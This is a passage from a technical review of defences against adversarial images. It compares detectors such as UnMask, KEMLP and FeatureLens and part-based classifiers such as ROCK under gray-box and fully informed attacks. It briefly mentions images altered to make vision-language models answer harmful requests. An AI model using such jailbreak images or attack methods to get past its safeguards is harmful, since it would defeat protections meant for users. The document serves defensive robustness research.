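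In another test, Gürel and colleagues attacked stop signs with visible physical changes instead of faint noise. Accuracy on the attacked signs rose from 5% to 87.5%. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 2.5, so it probably used only 40 images. Because it attacked only stop signs, the test also couldn't show whether the rules would cause other attacked signs to be misclassified as stop signs. Gürel and colleagues set the expected proportion of attacked images differently in the two tests, and an operator wouldn't know the right value in advance.

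They also prove that many weak models can add up to a strong defence. In the simplest case, there are $n$ models for each kind of rule. Each detects what it looks for with probability $\alpha$ when it should and $\epsilon$ when it shouldn't, with the roles of the two answers reversed for preventative models. The classifier is always right on benign images and always wrong on attacked ones. The combined accuracy is then at least

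$$1 - \exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the guarantee is 51% for one model of each kind and 97% for five. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true class and whether the image was attacked. This is doubtful, because a change that hides an octagon from one network may also hide the lettering from another.

Rules also need differences that someone can describe and a model can recognise. A shape rule separates a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but not a limit of 30 from a limit of 50. Separating those requires a model to read the number, which is close to the original classification task. ROCK, the part-based classifier mentioned earlier, also uses rules, which describe how parts link together.

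### Detectors that ignore the label

A simple way to recognise an agreement test is to change the label, keep the image the same, and see whether the output changes. If someone relabels an unaltered photograph of a bicycle as a bird, the evidence from UnMask, ConceptLens and SCEME changes, and the new label could break one of KEMLP's rules. The score from FeatureLens, the detector by Yang and colleagues, does not change.

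FeatureLens calculates all 51 of its statistics from an image's pixels. Nine describe how the image's detail is distributed between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a set of normal ones. None of them represents an object part such as a wheel or a beak, so they are no help in choosing a correct label.

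FeatureLens ignores the predicted label, which is an advantage on the attacks that agreement tests are worst at detecting, such as those that turn one dog breed into another. These may disturb the fine detail as much as an attack that turns a dog into a car. FeatureLens also works when there is no class label to check. Yang and colleagues tested it on a set in which half the images had been altered to make vision-language models answer harmful requests, and it classified 86.8% of the set correctly at an L-infinity limit of 16.

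FeatureLens has to be trained on attacked images. When Yang and colleagues tested it on kinds of attack that it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%. It also can't detect when the classifier mislabels an unaltered photograph, and it may flag an attacked image that the classifier still labels correctly.

### Preparation, blind spots and correction

The methods differ in what people have to prepare, which attacks they are likely to miss, and whether they provide a corrected answer:

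| Method | What people must supply | Attacks likely to go unnoticed | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnMask | Outlined parts and a parts list for each class | Wrong label has the same parts | Yes |
| ConceptLens | Class names and benign images | Vision-language model confuses the two classes | Not tested |
| Response profiles | General prompts, benign and attacked images | Responses stay normal and stable | No |
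| VALD | Benign images to set the threshold | Copies of the image give similar results | Yes, a caption |
| SCEME | Boxes and class names for objects | Wrong label suits the scene | Not tested |
| KEMLP | Rules, and models for shapes, colours and contents | Wrong label satisfies the same rules | Yes |
| FeatureLens | Benign and attacked images | Attack leaves the image statistics normal | No |

ConceptLens is the easiest of the agreement tests to extend to new classes, since it needs only their names and some benign images. It could in principle also correct labels by scoring the image against every class name and choosing the best match. But the vision-language model would then be a second classifier, and an operator might do better to use it instead of the protected one. The vision-language model would also have to recognise the classes, and it is less likely to recognise a factory's own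 components than birds and bicycles. The factory's engineers could probably write down what each component should look like, so rules or parts lists might work better there.

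## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Freitas and colleagues tested UnMask only against gray-box attacks. They expect it to resist better-informed attackers too, because they assume that changing all of an object's parts at once is much harder than changing its label. To pass off a bicycle as a bird, an attacker would have to change the label and also make the extractor detect bird parts instead of wheels, a saddle and a handlebar.

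Nobody seems to have published a test of UnMask against an attacker who knows the detector. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) note in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* that UnMask's evaluation included no such attack, and Xiong tested UnMask again in 2021 using only gray-box attacks. The best available evidence comes from part-based classifiers, which name an object only from the parts they find, so an attacker can't change the label without changing the part predictions. Researchers have attacked several of these classifiers with full knowledge of how they work.

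### How many parts have to change

UnMask doesn't flag an image if its part match is above $1-t$, so the attacker doesn't need to change every part. With $t$ at 0.6, a match just over 0.4 is enough. The table shows how many false parts the extractor would have to output for a wrong label to pass, assuming that it makes no errors of its own and that the person and the dog are fully visible.

| Object | Wrong label | Match before any change | False parts needed |
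|---|---|---|---|
| Bus from the front left | Car | 0.73 | None |
| Dog | Bird | 0.46 | None |
| Bicycle | Bird | 0 | 5, or 4 if the extractor also misses all the real parts |
| Person | Car | 0 | 10, or 5 if the extractor also misses all the real parts |

For similar classes, then, the attacker has nothing extra to do. The premise is more plausible for classes with few parts in common, which Freitas and colleagues recommend, because the attacker has to make the extractor report several parts that aren't in the picture.

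Still, one change to the image can shift many part predictions together, because a single network predicts all the parts from the same pixels. Producing five false parts is therefore not necessarily five times as hard as producing one.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) gives some idea of how many outputs an attacker can control at once. It tests an attack on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named attributes and then choose a class from those predictions alone. The attack tries to change the class while leaving every predicted attribute the same. On bird photographs with 112 attributes, it succeeded for 57.4% of images. Ordinary PGD, which ignores the attributes, did this by accident for 16.2%. The attack probably works because the model chooses the class using a strength for each attribute, so many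 small shifts can add up to a new class without any attribute flipping from "present" to "absent".

The bird result is less reliable than it seems, because the models had learned the attributes badly and got 15 or more of them wrong in about half the images. On artificial pictures of coloured shapes, where the models did learn the attributes, the success rates were 35.5% and 26.6%. This attack would usually fail against UnMask, since it changes the label but leaves the old parts in place. It does show that an attack can succeed even when it must satisfy many conditions at once, though keeping outputs unchanged is probably easier than moving several of them to chosen values.

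### Attacks on the networks that find parts

An attacker who has a copy of the part extractor can calculate its gradients just as they would the classifier's. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) reports an attack on PanopticFPN, a network that outlines and names everything in a picture. At an L-infinity limit of 4, the attack cut the network's panoptic quality, a combined score for finding, naming and outlining, to 1.5%. An attack from earlier research cut it only to 12.3%, so the network would have looked more robust if tested with that attack alone.

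Networks that outline object parts are no more robust than PanopticFPN, which outlines whole objects and background areas. Sitawarin and colleagues used PGD to attack the part-finding stage of two of their models. Adversarial training raised segmentation accuracy under attack from 9.6% to 62.6% for one model and from 7.8% to 65.5% for the other. UnMask's extractor apparently had no adversarial training, so a direct attack would probably make it much less accurate.

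To evade UnMask, an attacker must make the extracted parts fit the wrong label. Just damaging the extractor's output isn't enough, because UnMask raises an alarm if the extractor finds nothing. Part-based classifiers are informative here because an attack on them also succeeds only if the parts lead to a wrong class.

### How ROCK scores an object

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier called ROCK that checks which parts are present and also which ones touch. It takes its inspiration from a theory in psychology that people recognise objects by dividing them into components and noting how these fit together. ROCK processes an image as follows:

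1. A segmentation network divides the image into a grid of 28 by 28 locations and scores each location for every part of every class, and for background. Parts belong to one class only, so a bird's head and a cat's head are different parts.
2. For each class in turn, ROCK gives each location the best-fitting part of that class, or marks it as background.
3. It keeps only the largest connected patch of each part and discards the rest as likely errors.
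4. It checks the remaining patches against a list of linkage rules for the class, for example that a bird's torso touches its head and its legs.
5. It turns the rules that hold into a score for the class and outputs the class with the highest score.

The confidence in a rule $r$ for class $c$ is

$$P_r^c = \sum_{i,j} V_c(i,j)\, M_r(i,j),$$

where $M_r(i,j)$ is 1 at the locations that the two touching parts cover and 0 elsewhere, and $V_c(i,j)$ is the network's strongest response at that location to any part of the class. The score of the class is a weighted average over its list of rules $\mathcal{L}_c$:

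$$S_c = \frac{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{L}_c} N_r \, \mathbb{1}[r \text{ holds}]\; P_r^c}{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{L}_c} N_r}.$$

The weight $N_r$ is the number of times the link occurs in the training images, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the rule holds in this image and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the training images contain 600 links between a bird's head and torso, 300 between torso and leg, and 100 between torso and wing (these numbers are invented). In a new photograph the wing is hidden, and the head-torso and torso-leg rules hold with confidences of 50 and 40. The bird's score is $(600 \times 50 + 300 \times 40)/1000 = 42$. A visible wing with a confidence of 60 would raise it only to 48. ROCK therefore handles hidden parts better than UnMask, which counts a missing wing as heavily as a missing head.

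The rules also give an attacker more to do. A few stray patches of "cat ear" won't make a bird pass as a cat, because the false parts have to touch in the right combinations.

### ROCK's accuracy under attack

Li and colleagues trained ROCK on Pascal-Part-C, a set of 8,609 pictures in ten classes that they cut from PASCAL-Part, and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50. Standard gradient attacks don't work on ROCK directly, so they designed five attacks for it and reported whichever did the most damage. They also ran AutoAttack, using the gradients from the strongest of the five. These are the percentages of correct labels without adversarial training:

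| Attack | L-infinity limit | ResNet-50 | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Full knowledge, PGD | 1 | 3.5 | 28.2 |
| Full knowledge, PGD | 2 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Full knowledge, AutoAttack | 1 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| Full knowledge, AutoAttack | 2 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Repeated queries, final label only | 4 | 9.8 | 22.5 |
| PGD transferred from ResNet-50 | 8 | | 50.0 |

ROCK beats ResNet-50 in every row that has both figures, so classifying from parts does make attacks harder, but still not very hard. The full-knowledge attacks limited pixel changes to 1 or 2, a small fraction of the usual 8, and at a limit of 2 ROCK did slightly worse than random guessing among ten classes. The transferred attack could change pixels four times as much and still left half the labels correct.

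Results were similar on a second collection with 125 classes. ROCK's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 31.3% at a limit of 0.5 and to 10.7% at a limit of 1, compared with 20.2% and 3.9% for ResNet-50.

Adversarial training helped much more than using parts did. With the most elaborate of four adversarial training methods, ROCK labelled 31.7% of the Pascal-Part-C images correctly under AutoAttack at a limit of 8, compared with 26.3% for ResNet-50. Without adversarial training, ROCK labelled only 5.7% correctly, even at a limit of 2. Across the four methods, ROCK's lead over ResNet-50 ranged from 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points.

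### The contribution of parts and of rules

Li and colleagues removed components of ROCK one at a time to find out where its robustness came from. These results are for Pascal-Part-C under full-knowledge PGD:

| Version | No attack | Limit 1 | Limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines whole objects, no parts | 82.2 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Outlines parts, no rules | 84.8 | 19.4 | 1.7 |
| Parts and rules, all rules weighted equally | 81.1 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
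| Full ROCK | 80.7 | 28.2 | 8.6 |

At a limit of 1, the biggest increase is from ResNet-50's 3.5% to the 14.4% in the first row. That version labels each location with an object class and uses no parts. Having to change the labels at many locations seems to hinder the attacker whether or not the locations belong to named parts. Parts add another 5 points, the rules 8, and the weighting less than 1.

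At a limit of 2, parts without rules are no help, and nearly all of the remaining accuracy depends on the rules. But the rules are also the component whose robustness is hardest to measure, because two parts either touch or don't, and a yes-or-no step gives an attacker no gradient to follow. In the later PartImageNet++ paper, ROCK's lead author, Xiao Li, and colleagues warn that this non-differentiable step could lead to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

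Some evidence suggests that the yes-or-no step wasn't hiding a serious weakness. A search that used only ROCK's final labels didn't need gradients, so it might have found such a weakness, but it left ROCK's accuracy at 46.1% at a limit of 2, far above the 8.6% left by the gradient attacks. However, the same search left ResNet-50 at 32.1%, while gradient attacks reduced that network's accuracy to zero, so the search isn't sensitive enough to settle the matter. The 1.7% for parts without rules is the safer estimate of how much protection the parts gave.

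### Part-based classifiers without a yes-or-no step

Sitawarin and colleagues, including AmI's critic Nicholas Carlini, avoided the difficulty by building part-based classifiers that gradients can pass all the way through. A segmentation network outlines the parts, and a very small second network classifies the object from those outlines alone. In one design, the second network receives each part's outline shrunk to a 4 by 4 grid. In the other, it receives five numbers per part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of the part's centre, and its spread in height and width. The classifier can therefore use the parts' positions as well as which parts are present.

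They trained both stages together on PartImageNet images, grouped into 11 broad classes such as "quadruped" and "reptile", and tested them with AutoAttack at a limit of 8. TRADES, shown in the last rows, is a form of adversarial training with a setting that trades robustness for accuracy on benign images.

| Training | Classifier | No attack | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
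| Ordinary | Parts, shrunken outlines | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Parts, five numbers each | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Adversarial, PGD | Parts, shrunken outlines | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| Adversarial, PGD | Parts, five numbers each | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| Adversarial, TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 7.7 |
| Adversarial, TRADES | Parts, shrunken outlines | 90.9 | 19.8 |
| Adversarial, TRADES | Parts, five numbers each | 90.8 | 24.1 |

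The second and third rows are the strongest evidence against UnMask's premise. Both classifiers depended entirely on parts and misclassified every attacked image. Parts do help once adversarial training is added. At about the same accuracy on benign images, the part-based classifiers trained with TRADES were roughly two to three times as accurate under attack as ResNet-50.

In example pictures from an adversarially trained model, successful attacks leave the outlines of the parts mostly intact and separate from the background, but the model labels most of the object's pixels as parts from a different class. The parts therefore change together, which is difficult according to the premise. This was easier in one respect than it would be with UnMask, because a "quadruped head" that becomes a "reptile head" keeps the same outline. Turning a wheel into a beak would mean changing the shape too,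 or adding a beak elsewhere in the picture.

These classifiers' robustness doesn't seem to come from blocked gradients. Their accuracy dropped below 2% when the researchers raised the perturbation limit to 32, as it should if an attack is working properly. The researchers also tried attacks that targeted the outlines first and the label second, but none did better than AutoAttack.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) offers a theoretical reason why detailed labels might help. Networks trained only on class labels tend to blend several features, which an attacker can exploit. In the paper's theory and experiments, training with labels for the separate features made classification more robust.

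The PartImageNet++ paper applies the idea to ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a multi-scale part-supervised recognition model (MPM). MPM is a ResNet-50 with small extra branches attached to three of its internal layers during training. The branches are trained to outline the object's parts, which pushes the layers to represent those parts. Li and colleagues remove the branches after training, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower than an ordinary ResNet-50 and has no yes-or-no detection step.

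After adversarial training at a limit of 4, MPM correctly labelled 67.8% of benign images, 39.1% of images under AutoAttack at the same limit, and 13.6% at a limit of 8. The same network trained without parts scored 67.1%, 38.1% and 12.6%. The one-point gains under attack are close to the margin of error for 10,000 test images, although MPM was also ahead under two other kinds of limit. With 1,000 classes and a strong baseline, part labels seem to add a little robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

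MPM's lead over the earlier part-based classifiers is larger. On ROCK's 125 classes, it scored 42.3% at a limit of 4, against ROCK's 34.2%. On the 11 broad classes, it scored 43.7% at a limit of 8, against 39.4% for Sitawarin and colleagues' model. Li and colleagues caution that these models were trained on different data. For a fairer comparison, they trained the two-stage design on ImageNet themselves, and it scored 38.7% at a limit of 4, almost the same as MPM.

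### From part-based classifiers to detectors

An attacker with a copy of UnMask's extractor could probably corrupt the parts it reports. Adversarial training would make this harder, but it lowered the accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' part-based classifiers on benign images from about 95% to 86%. An extractor trained this way would probably also find parts less reliably in ordinary photographs, so UnMask would raise more false alarms or need a looser threshold. MPM couldn't replace the extractor because it no longer outlines parts after training, but it could serve as the classifier that UnMask protects.

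The accuracy figures don't apply to UnMask, because they measure how often a classifier labels images correctly, not how often a detector flags attacks. The attacker's task also differs, since any wrong label counts as a success against a part-based classifier, while an attack on UnMask has to fool two separately trained networks with one small change and produce false parts that match the classifier's particular wrong label.

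It is uncertain how much it helps to make the attacker fool the extractor as well as the classifier. An ordinary classifier can be fooled with very small changes. ResNet-50 misclassified every attacked Pascal-Part-C image at a perturbation limit of 2, so an attacker with a limit of 8 could make much larger changes to fool the extractor too. The two aims could still conflict, because the pixel changes that best fool one network may not work well on the other. Only a direct test would show how often this happens.

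In other respects, a detector is easier to fool than a part-based classifier. UnMask accepts any label whose part match clears the threshold, even if the true class matches better, whereas fooling a part-based classifier requires making the wrong class score higher than all the others.

An informed attacker can also leave the predicted label unchanged and disrupt only the extraction of parts, so that UnMask raises an alarm about a correctly classified image. The image wouldn't count as an adversarial example, because the classifier still gets it right, but enough false alarms could lead an operator to ignore UnMask's warnings. This attack should also be easier than evading UnMask, since the attacker only has to make the extractor fail, not make it report particular parts.

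Detector-aware tests are practical, and researchers have run them on other detectors. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) introduces a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a classifier's internal features, and its evaluation includes attackers with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. The detector that compares an image with 70 general prompts lost accuracy in such a test but stayed well above chance. Attackers who know a detector don't always defeat it, so we can't predict UnMask's performance from other detectors' results alone.

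### Is a gray-box test enough?

Freitas and colleagues describe an attacker with no access to the classifier or the defence as the most realistic kind, because outsiders can rarely see how a system works. On that view, their gray-box test already favours the attacker by providing an exact copy of the classifier. Many real attackers also won't have the skill or patience to reconstruct a private extractor. ROCK's results show that secrecy can help a lot. It labelled half the images correctly when the attack was computed on another network at a limit of 8, but fewer than a tenth when it was computed on ROCK itself at a limit of 2.

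This protection depends on keeping the extractor secret, not on checking parts. Freitas and colleagues published UnMask's code, data and trained models, so an operator who uses the published extractor has no secret to keep. Training a new one on PASCAL-Part would help less than it might seem, because attackers can download that dataset too.

An attacker may not need a close copy. Li and colleagues computed attacks on an ordinary classifier that had the same internal design as ROCK's segmentation network but was trained only on whole-object labels, without part outlines. At a limit of 8, ROCK's accuracy was 29.5% against these attacks, compared with 50% against attacks from a standard ResNet-50. An attacker can also query the system, because an operator can hide an extractor's weights but usually can't hide whether the gate opened. ROCK's accuracy fell to 22.5% at a limit of 4 against a search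 that used only its final answers.

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key, partly because a key is easy to replace. A part extractor is harder to replace, and a retrained one might be vulnerable to the same images.

Gray-box tests are also poor at distinguishing strong defences from weak ones. Li and colleagues tested ROCK on a simple task with two classes, faces and bodies, that had no parts in common. This resembles the low class overlap that Freitas and colleagues recommend for UnMask. Under PGD attacks transferred from ResNet-50 at a limit of 8, ROCK labelled 98.5% of the images correctly. When the attacker knew the system, ROCK labelled only 45.2% correctly, even at the smaller limit of 2, which is worse than random guessing.

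The field had largely accepted this argument by the time UnMask appeared in late 2020. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, published the same year, researchers tested almost none of the new defences in 2017 against attacks designed for them, but tested a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Testing against informed attackers doesn't guarantee robustness either. The same paper broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to run such tests. On a smaller scale, the strongest of the five attacks designed for ROCK left 28.2% of labels correct at a limit of 1, and AutoAttack then lowered that to 23.3%. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack can only lower it.
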